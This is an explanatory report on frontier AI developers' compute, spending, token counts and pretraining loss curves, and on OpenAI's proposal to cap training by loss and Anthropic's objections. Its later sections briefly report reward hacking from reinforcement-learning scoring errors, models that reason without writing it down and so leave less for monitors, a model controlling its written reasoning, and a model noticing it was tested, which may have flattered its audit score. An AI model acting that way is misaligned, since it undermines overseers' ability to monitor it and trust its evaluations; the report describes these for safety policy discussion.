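The spending figures suggest that OpenAI's memo may have overstated Anthropic's compute, even though OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate it. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. If it had paid the same prices and grown on the same schedule as OpenAI, it would have had only about 680,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the range Epoch AI considers likely. But Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them because it uses many Amazon and Google chips. Two Amazon sites probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents before counting anything it rented elsewhere, which supports the higher estimate.

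It is hard to tell how much of Google's compute goes to Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, which rents out chips but also serves the Gemini models to businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Multiplying Google's total by the share running and by DeepMind's share gives 1.58 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind.

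Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI compute in a similar way. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running and used many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI attributes about half of the total to Meta's AI division, a figure it calls "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest of the five to estimate, because nearly all its chips were in two data centres whose size SpaceX had described.

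This table gives the estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
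| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

The ranges overlap so much that the order is only a best guess. If the errors are independent and each range is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind, a 70% chance that Anthropic had more than Meta, and a 90% chance that OpenAI had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI is even more confident in the last comparison, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money than Anthropic during 2025.

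### A tenth of the world's AI compute

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it took two quarters, about 12 million were running and OpenAI used 15%.

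The five developers' estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to companies running open models, and to uses such as biology, recommending videos and generating images. So the leading developers' compute could grow faster than the chip industry's output for a while if they took a larger share of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long. Suppose they together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Growth in that supply has also slowed. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024,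 according to Epoch AI.

### Spending in 2026

The September dataset stops at the end of 2025, and spending is the best evidence of what has happened since. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, while Anthropic's has been quadrupling.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Not public |
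| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | Not public |
| 2026 | $29 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third | $50 billion planned |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports, and Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its filings for a share sale. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160% of its revenue in 2025. On revenue of about $4.5 billion, that is about $7.2 billion, which is close to the leaked figure of $6.8 billion in the press.

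On these numbers, Anthropic's spending would rise from 42% of OpenAI's in 2025 to about 58% in 2026. If both companies kept growing at their recent rates, Anthropic would catch up in about two more years. Some forecasters quoted by Epoch AI expected both companies to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so Anthropic may catch up in computing capacity before it does in spending.

SpaceX, which was also preparing to sell shares, disclosed one of Anthropic's largest contracts in its filing. Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's whole compute bill for 2025. By October, further deals allowed Anthropic to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

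Suppliers' accounts also give clues to how much AI companies spend on compute. Nvidia told its investors that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI used the accounts of CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, to estimate that Meta spent at most about $800 million a year there in early 2026, because only two customers, neither of them Meta, each made up more than a tenth of CoreWeave's revenue.

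### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

When Anthropic's filing appeared on 26 October, some news reports put its future spending on compute at up to $567 billion and others at more than $800 billion. The filing left the total blank, so reporters had to work it out from its parts.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
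| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's TPU chips in 2028–2031 |
| About $832 billion | Purchases ($265.6 billion) and unstarted leases ($321.4 billion) at the end of June, plus about $245 billion agreed later |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in its amended filing of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same total in the amendment of 10 November |

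The reports of more than $800 billion probably came from a sum like the one in the third row. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's categories overlap and can't simply be added, but the sum is within 10% of the total Anthropic later gave.

The lower figure, $417 billion, seems to be incomplete. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed these agreements on 31 December 2025, but that is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's balances for that date, which total only about $105 billion for purchases and leases together. The figure more likely covers agreements signed after that date, in which case it leaves out the older ones. It also includes the TPU estimate, which Anthropic did not include in its table of commitments.

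Even the correct total is easy to misread because it covers so many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion is the most useful of these figures for forecasting. It is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter, so the company's spending has to keep growing quickly to meet the contracts it has already signed.

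Companies also can't use the compute they have committed to buy until suppliers deliver it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If a data centre opens a year late, the commitment total stays the same, but Anthropic has to wait for the chips.

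### What a dollar buys

Spending is a poor measure of compute because companies pay very different prices for it. The first three rows of this table come from Epoch AI's estimates, and the last is the price of SpaceX's contract with Google divided by the number of chips the contract probably covers.

| Buyer | Price per H100-equivalent per hour |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, using Google's own chips | Under $1 |
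| Meta, on long cloud contracts signed in 2025 | $1.20–1.50 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | About $1.95 |
| Google, renting from SpaceX from October 2026 | About $4.50 |

A billion dollars would therefore buy at least four and a half times as much compute at the top of the table as at the bottom. The last figure is rough, because Epoch AI presumes that the 110,000 chips in the contract are Nvidia Blackwells, and the price of $920 million a month may also cover other services. But that price is high enough that Google must have been badly short of capacity, despite owning more than anyone else.

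Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show the same problem within one company. Its compute bill rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, and $5.0 billion of that was for short-term contracts. According to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), this compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under long contracts.

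Anthropic didn't say how much more it paid for short-term compute than for compute under long contracts. If the short-term price was double, the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute bought only as much as $2.5 billion would have under long contracts, and all its compute would have cost $7.4 billion at long-contract prices. Spending rose 77% from the second quarter, but compute would have risen only 32% if Anthropic had bought everything on long contracts in the second quarter. It probably had some short-term compute then too, so compute likely rose by between 32% and 77%.

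The same purchases hurt Anthropic's profits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72, and that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the quarter also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, more than the whole loss.

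Owners and renters also record the cost of compute at different times. Anthropic records rent in the quarter it uses the chips, while SpaceX pays for its chips when it buys them and spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Comparing SpaceX's purchases with Anthropic's rent for the same quarter would therefore mean comparing several years of compute with three months of it.

### Counting tokens instead

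Some companies publish the number of tokens their models process, which looks like a more direct measure of how much compute they use to serve customers. Google has published the longest series. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2025 that the company was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. The figure rose to 980 trillion by July and 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10^15) by October.

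The number of tokens Google processed rose about 50-fold in the year to spring 2025, but its compute can't have grown nearly that fast. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute rose less than fourfold over all of 2025. Most of the extra tokens must have needed much less compute each, or been processed on chips previously used for something else.

Automatic summaries are one likely reason the token count is so high. Google places text written by a model above many of its search results, so people add to the count even when they didn't ask for an AI answer. Reasoning models add even more, because the count includes their reasoning. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer produces 26 times as many tokens as one that gives the same answer directly. The count can also include text that a model reads, and an agent working on a large program may read the same files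 many times.

The compute needed also depends on model size. Processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month with models of 10 billion active parameters would take 2.6 × 10^25 operations, assuming two operations per active parameter per token. That would require about 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 10% of peak speed. Models of 100 billion active parameters would need about 500,000. The parameter counts and the 10% are illustrative, but a tenfold range in model size is realistic, since companies use small models for simple, frequent jobs such as search summaries.

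Companies also count different things. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was processing 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. That is about 260 trillion a month, a fifth of Google's total, but it excludes ChatGPT. Google reported a comparable figure that month of 7 billion a minute for customers using its models directly, which is less than a quarter of its total. Google's apparent fivefold lead therefore falls to about 17% when both companies count roughly the same kind of use.

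Microsoft reported processing 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, half of them in March. The count covered its platform for developers, where many customers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own count may or may not include those customers' tokens, so adding the two totals could count some tokens twice, while using OpenAI's total alone could miss some.

A series of token counts is more useful for following one company over a few months, if its products don't change much. Even then, a jump could come from more customers, longer reasoning or a new feature that runs automatically.

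### Did compute predict who was ahead?

Among the leading companies, the ranking by compute matched the ranking by model capability fairly closely at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google had the most compute, and their models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were at or near the top of the broad capability indices. Anthropic was third in compute, and its best model was close behind theirs.

Further down the ranking, compute was a poor guide to how well companies competed. At the end of 2025, Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but, after the disappointing Llama 4, no model that could compete with the leaders. A year earlier, Epoch AI estimates, Meta's AI division had about 248,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic 209,000 and xAI 203,000, differences too small to rank the three given the errors in the estimates. Over the next year Anthropic became the leading supplier of AI to businesses, according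 to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and neither of the other two came close. Something other than the number of chips must account for most of that difference.

Anthropic's rise in 2026 is a clearer case of compute failing to predict which company would do well. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent investors a letter in April that presented its compute as an advantage over Anthropic. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argued that Anthropic was likely to suffer for having underestimated demand. Amodei had said in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk with their spending.

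OpenAI was right that it had more compute than Anthropic, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue. Companies often report revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue extended to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, while OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's run rate reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

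Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in accounting. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts all the revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only its own share of such sales. OpenAI estimated early in 2026 that its method would remove about $8 billion from Anthropic's $30 billion. Cutting $68 billion by the same proportion would leave about $50 billion. Anthropic would still have at least matched OpenAI's revenue, although it started the year with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute and less than half of its compute spending.

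Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were close too. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, but those tasks come from a single organisation, whose own staff graded the results.

taekim's prediction did come partly true, because Anthropic paid for its shortage in the third quarter. It had to buy $5.0 billion of compute at high short-term prices, and its profit margin fell. Its revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Global Data Center Hub quotes the filing as saying that customers have consistently wanted more than the company's compute could supply, so more chips might have brought in more revenue. Price cuts and competition probably slowed growth as well,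 and the accounts can't separate these causes.

Compute and success also affect each other. Anthropic's customers gave it the money and credibility to sign $900 billion of contracts, which should give it far more compute in a few years. SpaceX had around 1.4 million H100-equivalents by September 2026, and of the five developers, only OpenAI and DeepMind had used more than that nine months earlier. But SpaceX was renting some of them to companies whose models were selling better. A ranking of companies by compute in 2027 may therefore closely match a ranking by success, even if the compute didn't cause the success.

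### The United States and China

The compute gap between the United States and China is much larger than the gaps among the leading American companies. In early 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing capacity in known AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. China's share is uncertain because many Chinese owners don't publicise their machines.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing than Nvidia's for the same power.

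Colossus 2 had roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, so 7% of that is around 80,000. The world's largest AI data centre was about that size in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. By that measure, China's big sites are a little over two years behind. This compares single sites, though, and a developer can spread its work across several sites or rent chips abroad.

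The gap between individual companies also seems large. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2024 range from about 200,000 H100-equivalents at xAI to 420,000 at DeepMind, or four to eight times DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips. The real difference was probably larger, because some of DeepSeek's chips were the slower H20s. Amodei's guess that the major American companies had at most two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek now looks too low.

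Chinese models are closer to American ones in ability than the gap in compute would suggest. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best openly downloadable model on its index of hacking ability, and that it matches the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A company that is catching up needs less compute than the leader did, as DeepSeek showed, and a single good model takes only a small fraction of a large company's chips.

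A shortage of chips hurts a company more after training than during it. A company with few chips can release a strong model but may be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of AI agents on its own research. If AI comes to do more of the research, a Chinese developer could find it harder to stay only six months behind, even with equally good researchers.

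## The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 10^26 statement

A count of chips shows how much compute a company can put into training, but not how well the training worked. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published the pretraining loss, which measures this, for a long series of their models, including some they hadn't released.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November in an article that proposed using loss to set limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December with his company's figures and three objections to such limits. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

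### Perplexity, with an example

Perplexity and loss are two forms of the same number. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1 to "really" after "I", 0.5 to "like" after "I really", and 0.02 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 10 here, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

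Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. A compression program can give short codes to tokens that a model rates as likely and long codes to those it rates as unlikely. With an ideal code, the three tokens in the example would take about 10 bits, and fewer with a better model.

Suppose another company's software splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate". Its model gives "choc" a probability of 0.02 and then "olate" a probability near 1, so it predicts the sentence as well as the first model. But the total of 6.91 now covers four tokens instead of three, so the loss drops to 1.73 and the perplexity to 5.6, even though the model predicts no better. Dividing the total by the number of characters would give both models the same score.

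OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The test text also affects the loss, because computer code is usually more predictable than prose. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company used its own text and units. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 therefore can't be used to judge which model predicts text better.

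Even the shapes of the curves are only roughly comparable. Each text has a minimum loss that no model can go below, and a curve flattens as it approaches that minimum.

### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The first two losses in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses and the scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese technology publication.

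| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unknown to Anthropic |

After GPT-4, the curve stayed nearly flat until the end of 2025, except for GPT-4.5, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 on. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

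If the scores are per token, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%. Pachocki connects this seemingly modest change to large changes in ability, and reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Some of the curve's shape could be an artefact. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi relays a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be 0.859 on the old scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4 that wouldn't appear on the chart. This could explain part of the flat stretch, but not the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

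Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, raised a separate concern that a test on code may exaggerate recent models' general progress because they train on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the perplexity of 19 openly downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the results on the three were strongly correlated. That makes a purely code-based explanation less likely, but it can't rule one out for OpenAI, which may have trained its newer models on private code similar to the test set. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

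Raschka took the chart as confirmation that pretraining had never stopped improving. That seems right for 2026. For the previous two and a half years, the chart supports him and the sceptics about equally, since GPT-4.5 was the only clear improvement and OpenAI soon went back to models with higher loss.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's series starts with Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.295 in February 2024. The later figures in 机器之心's account cover three unreleased models. That account dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it in November.

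| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
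| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in 2026 depends on which models one includes. Loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026 with a loss of 0.250. It then fell hardly any faster, at 0.022 a year, until the release of Fable 5.2 in November. The internal models show a steeper fall, from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in November, which is a rate of 0.043 a year, about double the earlier one.

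Even the doubling may be exaggerated. A released model has usually existed for some time before its release date, so a line from a released model to an internal one makes progress look faster than it was. Cotra and Denain avoided this problem with OpenAI's data by leaving the internal model out of their fit.

OpenAI's loss barely fell for years and then fell about seven times as fast, while Anthropic's fell at a fairly steady rate on average and may have sped up recently. OpenAI may partly have been catching up on pretraining, which it had neglected while it concentrated on reasoning models.

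The internal models also show roughly how far public rankings lag behind the companies' best models. In August Anthropic already had a model with nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Its internal model with the lowest loss scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, and Kaplan confirms that this is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally.

### How closely loss tracks capability

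Loss and capability have improved together at both companies over several years, but over shorter periods capability can rise with little or no change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss.

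A model with a lower loss can score worse than one with a higher loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower, perhaps because the company had not finished the model's later training.

Cotra and Denain's comparison for 2026 supports the same conclusion. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss started falling several times faster, but the growth in its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much. The same fall in loss therefore does not always bring the same gain in points.

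Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. For reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted index scores as a linear function of release date and the base model's loss, adjusted for how the model splits text. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the improvement happened without any fall in loss.

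The fit is good for such a simple formula, with an R² of 0.90, but it describes what developers did when nothing limited their pretraining. A company that had to stop pretraining at a fixed loss would probably put more effort into later training, and its scores might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Ivanov himself doubts that the result applies directly to the leading closed models.

### Pachocki's proposal

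Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" that use perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once developers reached it, they would set the next limit. He also wants them to agree, before anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how outsiders would test the safety arguments.

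机器之心 explains why he chose loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a maximum as ordinary benchmarks do. It may be a warning sign of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, the stage that may make a model dangerous.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's released models kept improving at the 2026 rate, they would go from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to that range in five to six months, and an internal model would get there sooner. At the pre-2026 rate, the released models would take about three to four years. Nine months of data provides little evidence for choosing between these forecasts, though Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

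Pachocki says he doesn't know which capabilities to expect at 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

He acknowledges four weaknesses in the idea, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: loss is hard to compare across companies, it isn't tied to tests that call for a particular response, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. Larsen and colleagues think the first is easy to solve, because a third party could build a single test set for all companies. Davidmanheim worries that a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is and leave it to argue for an adjustment. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment wasn't hard and that the company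 hadn't made a specific proposal.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a limit could block the wrong models. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Companies could also raise their loss on purpose with almost no harm to their models' usefulness. Suppose a model learns never to write one harmless token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. If its probability for that token falls from one half to one in a billion, the average loss rises by 0.02. That would cancel nearly a year of OpenAI's pre-2026 progress, and users might never notice. Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity but could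 still be extremely capable.

An auditor would spot the missing Z, but other changes are harder to judge. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the training steps shrink near the end of pretraining, adding other goals to next-token prediction, and switching to a different training method. A company might have honest reasons for any of these. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses little by letting it rise. But to lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

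Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a scoring mistake in one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its users want. Such mistakes contributed to some recently reported incidents.

As evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Lower is better.

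| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The pattern fits his view that stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more easily, but he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. The comparison varies the strength of pretraining, but his objection is about what happens when a company applies much more reinforcement learning to a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't really test it.

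Better pretraining has its own risk, which is partly why Pachocki wants to limit it. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that monitoring models improve too, which may be true, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

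Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which applies to most plans for slowing AI. While companies waited at the limit, their researchers would keep finding better training methods. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as one published estimate suggests, a company that resumed after a year could get six times as much from the same compute. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could use the better methods sooner. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time and companies could improve the rules later, but they would prefer that it also limit research on pretraining methods.

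### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, which developers would apply after all training is complete. Kaplan would also add internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that research still involves people. Anthropic had already published figures on the last of these in September.

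He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to models that only staff can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Another idea, which Amodei had proposed, is a cooling-off period in which a company would wait some days after training a new model before using it for capabilities research, so that evaluators could examine it first. On 30 November Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

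A capability index would take more effort to distort than loss, but its scores can be hard to compare between companies. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models with the publicly available set-up, so the 3-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect how Anthropic ran the tests. An index score also comes after reinforcement learning, which is too late for the purpose Pachocki had in choosing loss. The two measures work better together than either does alone, and the two companies mostly agree on this.

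### Most Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic says that many of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

backslashN reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. A pretraining-only figure could have left out a large and growing part of the training compute. But even a total that includes later training can leave out the compute used to run experiments, generate synthetic data or train a teacher model.

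Vladimir Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, suggests that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos 5. If so, training Opus 4.8 itself could have taken little compute, because Anthropic had already trained Mythos 5, a much larger model.

Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26 and Opus 5 possibly is too, while Opus 5.5 could be above it along with Mythos and Fable. Nothing Anthropic disclosed contradicts that. The statement could therefore be true of a company that trains one or two very large models and many others with less compute.

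Nesov's revision shows how an outsider's estimate can go wrong. He had estimated the size of the Opus 4 models partly from Anthropic's prices and profit margins, and assumed a ratio of tokens to parameters. After the 10^26 statement, he lowered both the size and the ratio. The last column follows from the standard formula.

| Nesov's guess for Opus 4 models | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
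|---|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| After the statement | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The token count is a multiple of the parameter count, so an error in model size affects the compute estimate twice. Cutting the parameters by less than a third and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters lowers the estimate by a factor of four. To keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's profit margins, he also had to assume that the company used its chips less efficiently when serving customers. He adjusted the new estimate to fall below 10^26, so it doesn't confirm the statement.

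He guessed that Mythos 5 had 1.3 trillion active parameters, which implies about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the old ratio and half that at the new one. Anthropic's statement doesn't show whether either estimate is right, since Mythos 5 may be one of the exceptions.

Other forecasters had started from the size of Anthropic's clusters. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for two to four months performs 1 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations. Companies spend most of their research compute on things other than their next big model, although it was natural to assume that a company with such a cluster would use all of it for that model. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a million H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. A training run below 10^26 FLOP is therefore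 not evidence that Anthropic was short of chips for training.

Anthropic had made a similar correction in early 2025. It told a writer who had discussed Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model would not count as a 10^26-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. The 2026 correction is more surprising because it came after nearly two years of growth in the company's compute. Forecasters had reasonably taken "much bigger" to mean that later Claude models would soon pass 10^26.

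### What a tenfold error does to estimates of progress

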